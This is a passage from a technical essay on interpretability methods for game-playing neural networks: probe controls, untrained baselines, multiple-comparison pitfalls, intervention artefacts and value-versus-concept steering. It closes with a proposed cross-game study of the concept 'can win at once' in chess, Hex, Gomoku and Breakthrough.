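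*Refit the Probe* offers a version that suits games better. It gives each sequence another sequence's full run of labels. In a game, this would preserve how labels change from the opening to the end while breaking their link to individual positions. On a nested-bracket task, control probes scored about 24%, matching the accuracy predicted by place in the sequence, while real probes reached 100%.

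Critics have questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to the original control task is pure memorisation. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random label never changes, so the real and control tasks are difficult in different ways. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to an untrained network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on how clearly a layer represents individual words, as well as on the probe. If a layer in a chess network represents piece counts more clearly than a layer in a Hex network does, their selectivity scores won't be comparable.

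### Probes on untrained networks

Fitting the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much information comes through without any learning. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games. Linear probes then had to identify the contents of each square, with 13 possible answers, and to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050:

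| Network | Squares | Player's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 16 layers | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| Untrained, 16 layers | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| Trained, 8 layers | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| Untrained, 8 layers | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Many squares are empty or still hold their original piece, so a probe can reach a high accuracy without tracking the game. If we didn't have this comparison, 75% accuracy on 13 possible answers would look more impressive than it is.

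An untrained network's score depends on its architecture. According to Pálsson, convolutional networks preserve the layout of their input even with random weights, while fully connected layers scramble it. An untrained convolutional network for Hex may therefore score higher than an untrained chess network of another type.

Subtracting the untrained score doesn't show how important a concept is either. In Pálsson and Björnsson's experiments with Stockfish, it slightly lowered the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and a concept's importance, from 0.69 to 0.64, whereas comparing with networks trained without the concept raised it.

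Other altered networks can serve as controls for narrower questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests randomising only some layers or using checkpoints from partway through training. For the concept "can win at once", an early checkpoint that already counts stones but plays badly would be a stricter control than a network with random weights.

### The best match among thousands

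*Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested so many regions that some appeared to respond by chance. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Without correcting for the number of tests, it finds activation patterns that correlate with the reviewer's opinion in 300 sentences from film reviews.

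The same thing can happen when someone looks for a Hex feature that matches a chess concept. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 4,096 features, none of them related to immediate wins or to each other. On 200 positions, half of which contain an immediate win, each feature scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of the 4,096 should score about 63% by chance.

The researcher can avoid this by choosing the feature on one set of positions and scoring it on another. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can repeat the entire search with shuffled labels, as Gröger and colleagues did for similarity scores. The search includes the choice of layer, probe type and step size. Both methods protect only against chance. A feature that tracks how late it is in the game would still pass on every new set of positions, because its correlation with winning is real. *Dead Salmons*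 similarly notes that a standard statistical correction removes the effect in its own example, and it considers cases harder when an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

None of these controls shows that a network uses the information a probe detects. In a study of language models, Usama and Chang fitted probes on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels and 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the relevant information from the activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. The models therefore seem to share a little information about correctness but hardly use it.

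An intervention rules out correlation in the data as the only explanation, because the researcher changes the activations while keeping the position the same. But the effect can be weak even if the network uses the concept. If a network has several ways to find a winning move, removing one may change nothing, which *Dead Salmons* calls overdetermination.

A strong effect can also mislead, because the intervention may produce activations that never occur in play. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that this can happen even when every number comes from a real input. Suppose a layer has two activations, and every real position gives a point within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). One position gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0) produces (1, 1), which is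 outside that range at a distance of 1.41. Grant and colleagues also found such shifts in three common intervention methods.

Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. For example, a later unit might compute max(0, x − 5), where x never exceeds 4.5 in a real game, so the unit always outputs 0. If an intervention raises x to 7, the unit outputs 2. If that output happens to favour the move the researcher predicted, the experiment will succeed through a mechanism that the network never uses in real games.

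Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted units like this in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. They could switch the planted units off, so they knew which successes depended on those units. Measuring how far an intervention moves the activations from their normal range didn't work as a warning sign. On one of the two tasks, the two standard versions of this measure had an ROC AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 at picking out the false successes, worse than guessing.

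A test on later layers did better. Liu and Chen forced every later unit to stay within its range from ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the effect survived. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual units out of range. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. The test also found almost no false successes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes of one deliberately restricted method on one task looked suspicious. False successes may therefore be uncommon with ordinary methods, but nobody seems to have measured how often they occur in a chess or Hex network.

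Karvonen's chess experiments show that interventions can work but can also have side effects. He deleted a piece from the network's internal board by subtracting a probe direction, then checked whether the network's next moves were legal on the altered board. In the 16-layer network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. But deleting one pawn also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct, and very large interventions in other experiments produced illegal moves and random characters.

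### Steering the value output

When a researcher intervenes by adding the concept "can win at once", the value output should rise. But it could rise in every game even without a shared concept, because the probe's direction may partly be a direction for value.

Take a toy network with two activations. The first measures how well the mover stands, and the value output is its tanh. The second records whether a win is available, and the log odds of the winning move are three times this number. Because the two go together in real games, the probe learns the mixed direction (0.8, 0.6). In a position with a win, the activations are (1, 1), so the value is 0.76 and the winning move has log odds of 3, or a probability of 95%. Three interventions give different results:

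| Subtract | Value output | Probability of the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's direction, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | 77% |
| Its value part, (0.8, 0) | 0.20 | 95% |
| What remains, (0, 0.6) | 0.76 | 77% |

The first two interventions have the same effect on the value output, so that output can't distinguish a concept of winning at once from general optimism. The probability of the winning move can. In a larger network, the researcher can find the direction g along which the value output rises fastest and remove it from the probe's direction w:

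w′ = w − (w·g / g·g) g

This is accurate only for small pushes, since g changes as the activations change. Like any correction for a correlated quantity, it can also remove part of the concept. A useful check is to push along g alone until the value output changes by the same amount, then compare the effects on the winning move.

A higher win rate after adding a supposed "threat" direction would not show that the direction represents threats, because adding a direction for something as broad as skill can also raise the win rate. Karvonen computed the average difference between the network's activations in games by strong and weak players, and added it to the activations during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, the 16-layer network's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. No published experiment seems to have tested directly how often value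 steering is mistaken for concept steering in game networks.

### A proposed study of "can win at once"

No published study appears to have combined these controls across unlike games. Soemers and colleagues transferred weights between many games but did not probe them. Lovering and colleagues probed only a Hex network and state that they ran no counterfactual study. Chawla and colleagues came closest, using a probe from one game to steer a model in another, but all their games share an 8×8 board. The following design is therefore a proposal, and its numerical thresholds are suggestions.

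One transformer learns chess, Hex, Gomoku and Breakthrough by self-play. The researcher uses a single network because comparing separate networks would require fitting a rotation between their coordinates, and games this different have too few concepts in common to fit it. Each game has its own input format with scrambled cell numbers, so a match can't come from a common layout. The researcher trains the network three times from different random starts. For each position, the researcher averages a layer's activations over the board, which gives a list of numbers of the same length in every game.

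Breakthrough is the held-out game. The network learns to play it, but nobody uses its positions to fit probes, choose layers or set the strength of interventions. Ludii's functions for listing and applying moves can supply the labels, and a search program can confirm the slower wins:

| Game | Win at once | Winning, but not at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mate in one | Mate in two |
| Hex | One gap left in the chain | Two gaps left, each with two ways to close it |
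| Gomoku | Four in a row with a free end | Three in a row with enough free space on both sides |
| Breakthrough | A piece one step from the far row | A piece two steps away that the opponent can't stop |

The researcher matches the two kinds of position in each game by number of moves, number of pieces and the value estimate before tanh. With 2,000 test positions per game, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. A second set consists of pairs of positions that differ only minimally.

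| Test | Counts for a shared concept | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works in each game | Each game's own probe reaches 80% on matched positions and beats probes on the raw input, an untrained network and labels shuffled within phase by 15 points | A probe falls to about 50% after matching, or an untrained network does as well |
| The encoding is the same | A probe from one game keeps at least half of the target game's margin over 50%, in all six transfers among the first three games | Each game's own probe works but transferred probes stay near 50%, or a probe for phase or value transfers just as well |
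| The effect on play is the same | Subtracting w′ makes the winning move less likely in all three games, by more than equal pushes along phase, value or random directions | Only the value output changes, the control pushes work equally well, or the effect vanishes when later units stay in their normal range |
| The result holds in a held-out game | The fixed probe and the fixed intervention both work in Breakthrough | Breakthrough's own probe works but the fixed one stays near 50%, or the fixed intervention has no specific effect |

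Activations can have different averages in different games, so for the second test the researcher may refit the constant b in each new game, but not the weights w. In Breakthrough, the researcher must either keep b fixed as well or use ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on b. The third test uses positions that contain a winning move, because other positions have no such move whose probability could rise.

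Some outcomes would not settle whether the concept is shared. If the probes pass the first two tests but the interventions have no effect, the network may not use the concept, or it may have another way of finding the winning move. A probe may fail on averaged activations because averaging removed information tied to particular cells. If the fixed probe fails in Breakthrough, the researcher should check that the network plays the game well before concluding that the concept doesn't extend to it.

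A passing result would apply to networks that learn several games together, not to the separate networks AlphaZero trains for each game. Testing Atari networks would require a different concept, since most Atari games have no single winning move. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents two emulators that reproduce the console's memory and screen exactly in 64 games. A researcher could use that memory to get exact labels for, say, whether one more hit will clear the last brick in Breakout.
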